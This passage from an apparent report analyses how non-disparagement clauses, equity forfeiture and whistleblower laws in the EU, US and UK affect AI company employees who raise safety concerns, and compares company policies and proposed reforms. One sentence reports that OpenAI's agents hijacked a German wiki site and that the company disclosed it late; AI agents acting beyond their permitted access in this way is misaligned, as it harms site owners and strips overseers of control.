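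Since August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their systemic risks. Ignoring a serious danger could therefore be a breach in Europe even if it is legal in most of the United States. An employee can report such a breach to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, through what Gitau and colleagues call the world's first whistleblowing channel specialized in AI. Two of them, Koch and Ganz, advised on setting it up.

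The directive, including its ban on waivers, mainly helps people who work in the EU, and the biggest AI companies employ most of their researchers elsewhere. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but if OpenAI then fires her or sues her under her contract, an American court or arbitrator will probably apply American law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive, so employees there have to rely on British law.

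## Laws on speaking to the public and on forfeiture of pay

Most laws that protect employees who report to a regulator do not protect them when they give the same information to a reporter or an outside expert. Other laws limit silence clauses no matter who the listener is, but only on certain topics. Whether a company may cancel someone's equity for speaking depends largely on state contract law.

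### Why the listener matters

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, as saying that California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal if they go to the government or raise the matter inside the company, but not if they go to private third parties or the press. He was commenting after OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside group. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety organizations, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm opinion on the firings because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

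The limit is usually meant to protect trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. An agency can investigate a report and keep it confidential, but a company cannot get a secret back once it is public. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 follows the same logic. It gives whistleblowers immunity for revealing trade secrets in sealed court filings, or in confidential disclosures to officials or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. Arnow-Richman and colleagues note that employers must tell staff about this immunity. It does not cover a conversation with a professor or a safety tester. The First Amendment doesn't stop a private employer from punishing such a conversation either, since it restricts only the government.

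By contrast, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers and asked what it was hiding. There is a reasonable argument for his suspicion. OpenAI's agents had earlier hijacked a German wiki site, and Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers did. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outside testers in for six days. If employees may speak only to the government, and few officials can assess a technical warning, the company largely decides which incidents experts can examine.

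Bullock's position is convincing for some of the material in this dispute. Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would be useful to a competitor or a hacker. His position is weaker when an employee confidentially shows a failed safety test to an organization that already handles such secrets. Congress could protect disclosures to a short list of approved testers without protecting every leak to the press. The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further by protecting some public disclosures, for example when an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action in time, or when the worker reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger.

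Trade secrets also have no bearing on criticism based on public information, which a non-disparagement clause can forbid as well.

### State laws and the Speak Out Act

California's SB 331 took effect in January 2022 and extended the state's earlier NDA limits, whose effects researchers measured on Glassdoor. The California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021) bars any term in a separation agreement that prohibits an employee from disclosing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace", including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A clause that restricts what she can say about workplace conditions must state this right. An employer also may not make a current employee sign the right away to keep her job or get a raise. There is an exception for a negotiated settlement of a discrimination or harassment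 claim that the employee has already filed, even if only through the company's internal complaint process.

A general concern about AI, such as Jacob Coxon's warning that companies are racing toward dangerous systems, does not qualify, because he did not describe anything unlawful. The engineer whose company skipped a promised safety test has a better case. If SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, required the company to keep that promise, skipping the test was probably illegal. SB 331 might then let her tell a reporter without breaching her exit agreement.

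The company could reply that "in the workplace" covers only how an employer treats its staff, because the phrase appears in a statute about employment discrimination. It could also point out that SB 331 lets employers protect trade secrets, along with confidential information "that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace". If that condition applies only to confidential information, trade secrets remain protected even when they reveal an illegal act. The engineer seems to have the better argument about trade secrets, since a law against concealing illegal conduct would otherwise have a very large gap, but the meaning of "in the workplace" is more doubtful.

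Even if she is right about both, SB 331 only removes the contract as an obstacle. If she still works at the company, Bullock's point about dismissal applies to her.

SB 331 also gives departing employees a reasonable period of at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's exit papers expired after seven days, which usually include five business days. So the deadline would often have met the law's minimum, even though it left former employees little time to find a lawyer.

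New Jersey's 2019 law covers fewer topics. It stops an employer from enforcing any term in an employment contract or settlement that conceals the details of a discrimination, retaliation or harassment claim. The state's Supreme Court read the law broadly in *Savage v. Township of Neptune* (2024). Christine Savage, a police sergeant, had settled a sex discrimination lawsuit and signed a non-disparagement clause, then described her treatment in a television interview. The court held that the clause could not stop her from discussing the details of her claims.

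Illinois's Workplace Transparency Act originally protected truthful statements about discrimination, harassment and retaliation. Since January 2026 it has also covered truthful statements about other violations of employment law, including workplace safety rules. Those rules protect workers from hazards on the job, so they would rarely help someone who thinks a model endangers the public.

The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 is narrower still. It stops courts from enforcing an NDA or non-disparagement clause in a dispute over sexual harassment or assault, but only if the person agreed to the clause before the dispute arose, so it does not cover promises made in a later settlement. An AI researcher could rely on the act to talk about a manager who harassed her, but not about the models she worked on.

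### The labor board and *McLaren Macomb*

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions, restricted severance agreements much more broadly in *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had laid off furloughed staff and given them severance agreements with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. As Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) explains, the Board held that merely offering an agreement with such broad terms was illegal, even if nobody signed it.

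The ruling covers most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, managers or independent contractors. At an AI company, these exclusions may apply to many of the people who know most about safety decisions, because a researcher who directs a team could count as a supervisor.

The topic of the complaint is a bigger obstacle. Federal law protects employees who act for "mutual aid or protection", mainly meaning their benefit as employees. The NLRB (2026) summarized a case in which an employee of the Korean Resource Center in Los Angeles emailed an outside partner to complain that a mural the two organizations were planning was racially and culturally offensive. The Board accepted that the email grew out of earlier group action but rejected the claim of unlawful dismissal because the complaint was not for mutual aid or protection. An email to METR about a dangerous model looks similar. In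 the *Jefferson Standard* case (1953), the US Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programs without mentioning their labor dispute.

An employee of an AI company would be safer describing a danger as part of a complaint about working conditions. She could say that managers punish people who delay a launch, or that her team has too few staff to run its tests. The claim that the product may kill people would probably not be enough by itself.

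Even this protection may not last. In *McLaren Macomb v. NLRB* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the result against the hospital but avoided ruling on the Board's new standard. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, its chief prosecutor, withdrew the guidance on the Board's decision, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026). The Board still applied the decision in April 2026, in a case against Prime Communications, but two of the three members said they were open to reconsidering it.

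By tradition, the Board overrules a precedent only with three votes. By September it had a three-member Republican majority, which overturned a different 2023 decision that month, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026). In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, the current general counsel, Carey (2026), confirmed in August that she was asking the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* too, in a case about a medical practice, Valley Radiology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) stresses that the decision stays binding until the Board overrules it. The Board had not done so by early December, but employees may not be able to rely on the decision for long.

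Threats to vested equity might still be illegal if the Board returns to its more permissive test from 2020. According to the Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, a judge who applied that test to the Michigan hospital approved its agreements partly because they "did not impact their previously accrued benefits". It would be hard to say the same of OpenAI's threat to cancel units that employees had already earned.

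| US rule | Who can use it | Topics | Would a general AI safety concern qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 331 | Current and former employees | Conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful | No, unless it involves a likely violation of law |
| New Jersey, 2019 law | Current and former employees | Discrimination, retaliation and harassment claims | No |
| Illinois, Workplace Transparency Act | Employees, former employees and applicants | Violations of employment law | No, unless it concerns hazards to staff |
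| Speak Out Act | Anyone who signed before the dispute | Sexual harassment and assault | No |
| *McLaren Macomb* | Most private-sector employees below supervisor | Pay and working conditions | Only as part of a complaint about working conditions |

### British law on NDAs

British law is better for someone with a safety concern, although its latest reforms deal with other subjects. On November 24, 2026, the government announced that from January victims of crime would be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they had signed an NDA. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026) also promises that "all new NDAs" between workers and employers will lose their relevant confidentiality terms if the worker experiences or sees harassment. It does not mention AI or other safety concerns.

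The government will set out its plans for freelancers next year. The Liberal Democrat MP Layla Moran had raised the subject in Parliament a week earlier. In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, Moran (2026) called the prime minister's response remarkably quick but argued that the law should protect everyone.

In the annual Orwell lecture in London, Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom an arbitration order bars from promoting her memoir about Facebook, called for the UK's NDA ban to apply to existing agreements. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, she said society was relying on people "silenced by contract" to warn it about the technology industry's most dangerous product.

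Her argument is strongest for clauses that never expire. A rule about new contracts doesn't help someone who signed a lifelong promise in 2020. But employers paid for some of these promises when they were legal, and some victims settled because an NDA kept their own names private. Parliament could protect those victims by letting only them waive confidentiality. Unfairness to employers is harder to avoid, which is why legislatures often limit new rules to new agreements. California's SB 331, for example, widened the state's rules on settlements, but only for agreements made since January 2022.

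A retrospective ban would do little to help AI insiders unless it also covered more topics. It might let Wynn-Williams repeat her allegations of sexual harassment, but not those about China. Even the harassment allegations might not be protected, because Meta is enforcing her agreement through an arbitration that she is challenging in an American court.

For employees of Google DeepMind in London, an older law, the Employment Rights Act 1996, matters more. It voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can concern a danger to someone's health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. The act also protects some disclosures to the press. For a disclosure to the press to qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in going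 public. She must usually also have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The act drops that last requirement when the failure is exceptionally serious.

If a DeepMind engineer in London finds that a skipped safety test has put users in danger, tells her manager and gets no answer, she may then go to a newspaper. She would have a serious argument that her non-disparagement clause is void for that disclosure. An engineer in San Francisco who did the same would need good reason to believe the company had broken a law, and could still lose her job.

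However, the danger must be "likely", and in *Kraus v. Penna* a British employment appeal tribunal took the word to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% would have trouble meeting that standard, even though that chance is alarmingly high. The act also protects only disclosures of information. A former employee who argues that Google should not sell AI to armies is giving an opinion, so the clause could still apply.

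### Delaware's rulings on forfeited pay

If one of these laws makes a silence clause void, a company cannot safely cancel an employee's equity for breaking it. But none of these laws covers much of the criticism of AI companies. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's 2024 promise not to enforce its terms did not change the law that had allowed it to propose them, so another AI company could propose similar terms. A court would then have to apply contract law, often Delaware's, because most large US startups are Delaware companies.

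In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (January 2024), Delaware's Supreme Court made it easier for companies to withhold pay from people who compete with them. The case concerned six former partners of a financial firm. Their partnership agreement entitled them to part of their money over the four years after they left, but they would lose whatever was still unpaid if they competed with the firm. A lower court had refused to enforce this term as an unreasonable restraint, and the Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that courts review ordinary non-competes for reasonableness because they can keep a person from working, whereas a forfeiture term leaves her free to compete if she gives up the money. Courts should therefore enforce a forfeiture term like any other agreed term, except in unusual circumstances such as bad faith or an unconscionable bargain.

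The court based that decision partly on the freedom of contract that Delaware law gives partnerships. In *LKQ v. Rutledge* (December 2024), it extended the decision to ordinary companies and employee stock. Robert Rutledge, a plant manager at the car parts company LKQ, had received RSUs on the condition that he give up the stock, or repay what he had made from it, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He joined one, and LKQ sued to recover the money.

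Neither case was about speech, but a company could argue that the same reasoning applies. It would say that a former employee with $2 million in vested shares is still free to criticize the company, and that if she does, she loses only a benefit she accepted on the condition that she would not. Delaware has a public policy against unreasonable restraints on competition. If that policy does not prevent courts from enforcing a forfeiture term, the company would say, a general interest in open debate should not either.

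The former employee could reply that she never had the choice the Delaware court described. Rutledge could read the nine-month rule when he accepted his stock, and a person usually knows whether she has joined a competitor. OpenAI's operating agreement mentioned only a release of claims, so employees who relied on it would have learned of the non-disparagement promise when they left. Even then, they could not be sure which remarks would count as disparaging. The promise also had no end date. When a danger stays hidden, many people who never signed anything are harmed too.

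She could add that the penalty bears no relation to the harm. If her criticism cost the company $50,000, ordinary damages would be $50,000, but a forfeiture would take 40 times as much without the company having to prove any loss. This is a fair complaint, but it applies equally to forfeitures for competing, which the Delaware court was willing to enforce.

A Delaware court might well enforce a term that made employees forfeit equity for criticizing the company, if the company stated that condition clearly when it granted the equity, limited it to a year or two, and exempted reports to regulators. The court would have much stronger reasons to reject a term like OpenAI's, which let the company write the condition after the employee had earned the equity.

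### Earned pay in California

California is far less willing than Delaware to let an employer take back what an employee has earned. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), its Supreme Court ruled that a company could not stop paying a retired employee's pension when he went to work for a competitor. Delaware's distinction between barring someone from a job and making them forfeit pay for taking it therefore carries little weight in California. But the court relied on a statute that protects people's freedom to work, so the ruling may not extend to employees who forfeit pay for criticizing a former employer.

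Wage law may help more. California employers must pay the wages an employee has earned, and section 206.5 of the Labor Code bars them from requiring a release before paying wages that are due. If vested equity counts as wages, requiring an employee to sign a release to keep that equity looks illegal, whatever the release contains.

Whether equity counts as wages is unsettled. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court let a company keep restricted stock when an employee resigned before it vested, because he had not yet earned it. That reasoning suggests that a company could not keep vested shares. But in *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), a state appeals court held that stock options are not wages under the Labor Code. The former employee still won damages for breach of contract over options he had lost, so wage law is not the only basis for a claim. OpenAI's units were neither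 ordinary shares nor options, which leaves their status especially unclear.

A company would also dispute whether California law applies. Section 925 of the Labor Code generally lets employees who live and work in the state reject an employment term that would deprive them of California law's protection, unless their own lawyer negotiated the term. The company would argue that the equity agreement concerns ownership of a Delaware company, not employment. This preliminary dispute could decide whether an AI researcher in San Francisco keeps her shares.

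### Whether vested equity can pay for a promise of silence

A promise is usually binding under US contract law only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Consideration does not have to equal the promise in value, and a few hundred dollars of severance could be enough. But a company generally gives no consideration if it only does what it was already obliged to do. For example, an employee might own $2 million in vested shares outright, and her company might offer to let her keep them if she promises not to criticize it. She would get nothing she did not already have, so the promise should not bind her.

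OpenAI's position was stronger than this, because its operating agreement had always made keeping vested units conditional on signing a release. The company could argue that employees had never owned their units outright, and that letting them meet the condition gave them something of value. A former employee could answer that the condition was only to give up legal claims, that doing so entitled her to her units, and that she received nothing more for promising not to criticize the company. Her argument seems better, but it depends on a judge or arbitrator agreeing that a "release of claims" does not include promises about future speech.

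Some statutes deal with the problem directly. Under federal law, workers aged 40 or over can give up age discrimination claims only in return for something they were not already owed, and must have at least 21 days to decide. An offer that expired after seven days would violate that rule, but the violation would cancel only the release of age claims, not the promise of silence. Illinois requires separate consideration for confidentiality terms in some settlement and termination agreements.

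Not everyone who regrets signing can successfully argue that the agreement lacked consideration. Valley Radiology offered to forgive about $25,000 of a signing bonus if a departing radiologist signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology practice’s severance agreement is unlawful, National Labor Relations Board rules*. Forgiving a real debt is consideration, so the problem with that agreement was that it violated labor law. Meta can cite the $780,000 payout that its lawyers say Wynn-Williams accepted as consideration. A company's promise not to criticize the employee is also consideration, so the mutual agreements that OpenAI left in force in 2024 are probably more enforceable than the one-sided ones it gave up.

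The argument is most useful to someone who signed and still has her shares, because to take them back the company has to rely on her promise. It doesn't help someone who refused to sign, because she made no promise that could lack consideration. The company would cancel her units under the equity agreement she accepted when she was hired, and the units themselves were the consideration for that agreement. She would have to sue and persuade a court that the original condition was unlawful or that the company had abused it.

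## Changes to company contracts and the case for keeping some clauses

A former employee who wants a court to void her non-disparagement clause has to hire a lawyer and wait. Her old company could remove the clause much faster, and since 2024 some AI companies have begun to do so.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, twelve days after OpenAI began releasing former staff from their non-disparagement promises, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Seven signed by name, including Daniel Kokotajlo, but all four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed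 the letter.

The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They asked those companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will help set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take these concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
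3. It will let them raise the same concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle goes further than OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units, because excluding a critic from a share sale would presumably "hinder" a vested benefit. The principle does not cover unvested equity, the largest cost for the current employee in the earlier example, but a company that honored the third principle could hardly dismiss her for speaking.

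The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but they did not define "adequate" or "failed". If the board examines an employee's concern and rejects it, the employee may think the process failed while the board thinks it worked. The letter also has no explicit exception for dangerous information, such as a way around a model's safeguards against helping to build weapons. The signatories ask only that people avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily".

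### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024, after an accusation on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used non-disparagement terms too. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June 1.

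These agreements put much less pressure on people than OpenAI's did. Someone who refused to sign a severance agreement lost money she had not yet earned but kept her shares. But some of the agreements were secret. McCandlish first described them as "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but a former employee replied that his explicitly forbade it. McCandlish then wrote that everyone was now free to say they had signed one, regardless of its terms.

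Anthropic also promised not to enforce old clauses against people who raised safety concerns, though it would keep honoring mutual agreements. Someone who wanted to criticize its military contracts might not know whether that counted as a safety concern. McCandlish invited anyone with concerns about an agreement to email the human resources department, but someone nervous about criticizing a company may not want to tell it first.

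### What the companies publish

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other leading AI company, and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive in the industry.

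The policy lets staff report to any outside authority without telling OpenAI first. It treats safety concerns as a separate category, which includes failures to follow the company's own safety framework. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, and about a month after some investigations it may check whether anyone has retaliated.

The same policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. It discusses going to the media only in an appendix on the EU, where the law protects some public disclosures. The policy therefore offers little help to an engineer in San Francisco who wants an outside expert's opinion on a failed test. The main text does not mention non-disparagement or equity.

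Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a whistleblowing policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Reports go to the executive responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credited the company with acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems generous, because California's SB 53, which requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, took effect two weeks later. Anthropic updated its whistleblowing policy in March 2026.

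Most other companies publish little or nothing. In January 2026 AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having no public whistleblowing policy. Its December 2025 list also included the French company Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, found no public policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. In July 2026 the institute was still urging all three Chinese companies to publish one.

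| Company | Whistleblowing policy | Known position on non-disparagement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public | Keeps it only in mutual agreements |
| Anthropic | Public for breaches of its safety commitments | Said it was removing it from standard agreements, but honors mutual ones |
| Google DeepMind | Public code of conduct only | Is dropping it from new contracts but not from old ones |
| Meta | Code of conduct refers to a policy that is not public | Is enforcing it against Sarah Wynn-Williams |
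| xAI | Private | None known |
| Mistral | None public, or only fragments | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics refers to rules that are not public | None known |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | None found | None known |

OpenAI's position comes from a company survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). In the same survey, Google said that it had clauses limiting public disclosure, but also that it broadly protected people who went to outsiders, such as journalists, when internal channels failed. DeepMind's staff protested against such clauses in their own contracts a year later. OpenAI also said it protected people who went to outsiders in those circumstances, but its added note mentioned only government agencies.

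The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) nevertheless gave both companies 10 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the media. A DeepMind researcher who relied on that score could have badly misjudged her own contract. Meta has the same gap between policy and practice. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

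Even a good policy may not bind the company that wrote it. AIWI warns that internal policies generally create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly provide for them, and that standard US employment terms let managers dismiss people at will. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the question of how much of OpenAI's first policy was public relations. A published policy does at least give employees and reporters a standard to hold the company to.

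### What confidentiality protects

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. If a company spends $100 million finding a better way to train models, a departing employee could give the method to a competitor in one conversation. A company that expected this would share less with its staff, including the people who check its models for danger. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That risk is some reason to oppose a law that protects every leak to the press, but very little reason to oppose one that protects confidential reports to a regulator.

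Security is an even stronger reason, because a leak can hurt people outside the company. An employee who publicly reveals an unfixed flaw in the systems that guard a model may help someone steal the model. OpenAI (2026) cites US national security as a reason for holding current and former staff to their confidentiality agreements. But the need for secrecy may end once the company fixes the flaw, and a company can easily describe an embarrassing fact as a security risk.

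Confidentiality also helps people speak honestly at work. A researcher may hesitate to argue for delaying a launch, or a manager to admit that he isn't sure, if their words could appear in a newspaper the next day. This justifies keeping secret who said what, but not hiding the outcome, such as a decision to skip a test that the company had promised the public it would run.

None of these reasons requires a ban on criticism. A former employee who reveals a secret breaks her confidentiality agreement whether or not she also criticizes the company.

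The arrangements for outside testers show how protecting secrets can be separated from restricting criticism. OpenAI said in its response to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey that it keeps pre-release test results under an NDA and reviews what testers want to publish about them. METR published a report after such a review and stated that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response. A company could offer former employees the same deal, with a right to remove secrets but not opinions. The review would need a short deadline, because the company could otherwise delay a critical article until people lost interest.

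### Whether anything justifies a promise not to criticize

The best reason for a non-disparagement clause is to settle a dispute in which both sides want protection. Suppose an engineer and her manager accuse each other of bullying. She wants to look for another job without the company calling her difficult, and the manager doesn't want her to keep repeating her accusation. A clause that binds both sides would help them both. A victim of harassment may also want privacy. Arnow-Richman and colleagues favor much tighter limits on NDAs, but they accept that the law should consider victims who prefer to keep their experiences secret.

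These reasons apply only to the personal dispute. The engineer can keep her manager from insulting her to recruiters without promising silence about a dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore keep their mutual agreements but exempt concerns about risks to the public, and let people say that they have signed one. Otherwise, a mutual agreement could prevent a senior safety researcher from voicing the criticism that outsiders most need.

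Severance is a harder case because the employee receives money the company didn't owe her, and she can turn it down. The company also has a fair complaint about one-sided stories, since it often can't answer a dismissed employee without revealing private details about her or her colleagues. Defamation law doesn't help if everything she says is true but incomplete. If three months' pay comes to $70,000 and she had no plans to criticize anyone, both sides may be happy with the exchange.

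But the people her warning would have protected are not part of the deal. Suppose that speaking publicly about a danger would have a 1% chance of preventing an accident that costs other people $100 million. Her silence then costs them $1 million on average, and neither she nor the company has to count that loss when they agree on $70,000. Severance can be fair payment for giving up her own legal claims or keeping quiet about a personal quarrel, but it is a poor reason to let a company buy silence about risks to the public.

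The remaining argument for non-disparagement clauses is that former employees' criticism makes managers wary. Managers may keep likely critics out of meetings and write less down if they expect to read about their decisions later. That would be harmful, but a confidentiality clause already covers the meetings. Staff also have less influence inside a company when they know that nobody can ever criticize it publicly, so a ban could weaken the internal debate it is supposed to protect.

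### Six repairs compared

The proposed changes remove different deterrents to speaking out. The table shows the effect of each change on its own for the former employee in the earlier example, who had $2 million in vested shares and believed there was a 10% chance the company would enforce her contract.

| Change | Her expected cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $279,000 | |
| Carve-out that covers what she wants to say | $80,000 | She may not read or trust it |
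| Vested equity separated from every exit promise | $85,000 | The company can still sue or keep her out of share sales |
| Equal access to share sales, if she sells half first | $152,000 | The company may not hold a sale |
| Time limit on the clause | $80,000 once it expires | The danger may not wait |
| Signed release from the clause | $80,000 | Her confidentiality duties usually remain |
| Legal defense fund | $259,000 | It does not replace lost shares |

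A carve-out helps an employee only if she knows about it and trusts it. If it lowers her estimate of the chance of enforcement from 10% to 5%, rather than to zero, her expected cost is still $179,500. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know their company's whistleblowing policy, and people are probably no better at remembering exceptions in contracts they signed years ago. Most carve-outs also cover only reports to government, so they leave the expected cost of talking to a reporter or a professor at $279,000.

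A short notice in plain language would help more than another legal paragraph. Arnow-Richman and colleagues suggest that employers should have to state that an NDA covers only technical information that is truly secret, not general skills and experience. A company could add three examples of criticism it permits, which would make it awkward to sue over similar remarks.

**Separating vested equity from exit promises** removes the largest cost in the example. None of the reasons for silence clauses requires letting a company cancel earned pay. If someone leaks a trade secret, the company can sue for the harm. The protection should be in the equity agreement, because later management can withdraw a statement made by email. It should also cover exit promises under any name, since OpenAI put its non-disparagement clause in a document called a release of claims.

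**Equal access to share sales.** If she sold half her shares before speaking, she would halve both the $200,000 she risks through cancellation and the $54,000 she expects to lose from a lower share price, reducing her total from $279,000 to $152,000. But a private company can keep her from selling for years, even if it cannot cancel her shares. Suppose she puts the chance of exclusion from sales at 10% and values shares she cannot sell at half as much. The threat of exclusion then costs her another $100,000, which the table does not include. A rule that former employees may sell the same percentage of their holdings as current ones would remove that threat. Companies use these sales to reward people who stay, though, and buyers may not want enough shares for everyone, so current employees would sometimes be able to sell fewer shares. The rule also does nothing if the company arranges no sale,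 and it doesn't let anyone sell using important information that the buyers lack.

A time limit on ordinary confidentiality would do companies little harm, because many technical secrets in AI lose their value within a few years. Information about weapons or security could stay secret for longer. A time limit works less well for non-disparagement, because a former employee's judgment is most useful soon after she leaves, but a one-year clause is still far better than the lifelong one in some DeepMind contracts.

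New contract templates do not help people who signed the old ones. Those people need a written release, signed by both sides, that also cancels any duty to hide the agreement's existence. OpenAI's 2024 emails left some recipients unsure about both points. A company should send releases to everyone without waiting for requests, so that nobody has to identify herself as a possible critic. Even then, someone who has been released may keep quiet because she still has to work out which of her opinions rest on confidential facts.

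**Legal defense funds.** AIWI offers defense grants and puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free. This can matter a great deal to someone without equity, though it makes little difference to someone with $2 million in shares at risk. In the earlier example of a lawsuit over a silence clause, the former employee's expected cost was $22,500, including $20,000 for her legal defense. A fund that paid for her defense would reduce that to $2,500. At $200,000 per case, a fund with $2 million could defend only ten people.

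Advising insiders before they speak out costs less than supporting them afterward. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer who is unsure whether a skipped test matters could describe the problem in general terms and find out whether it is worth pursuing. But the more unusual the problem is, the less she can say without identifying her company.

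The best first step seems to be letting employees keep their vested equity whatever they do or don't promise when they leave. This removes most of the cost of speaking out, the company can do it alone, and employees can check it by reading their equity agreement. Signed releases from existing non-disparagement agreements should come next, because better contracts for new employees wouldn't help people who are already bound by old ones.

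These changes do much less for current employees. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. A better exit agreement would not have prevented her dismissal, whatever the reason for it.

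A dismissed employee also usually forfeits her unvested equity, whatever the terms of her exit agreement. A company could reduce that loss by letting her shares continue to vest while an independent reviewer examined her claim of retaliation. OpenAI promises in its policy not to retaliate, but it does not offer continued vesting during such a review.
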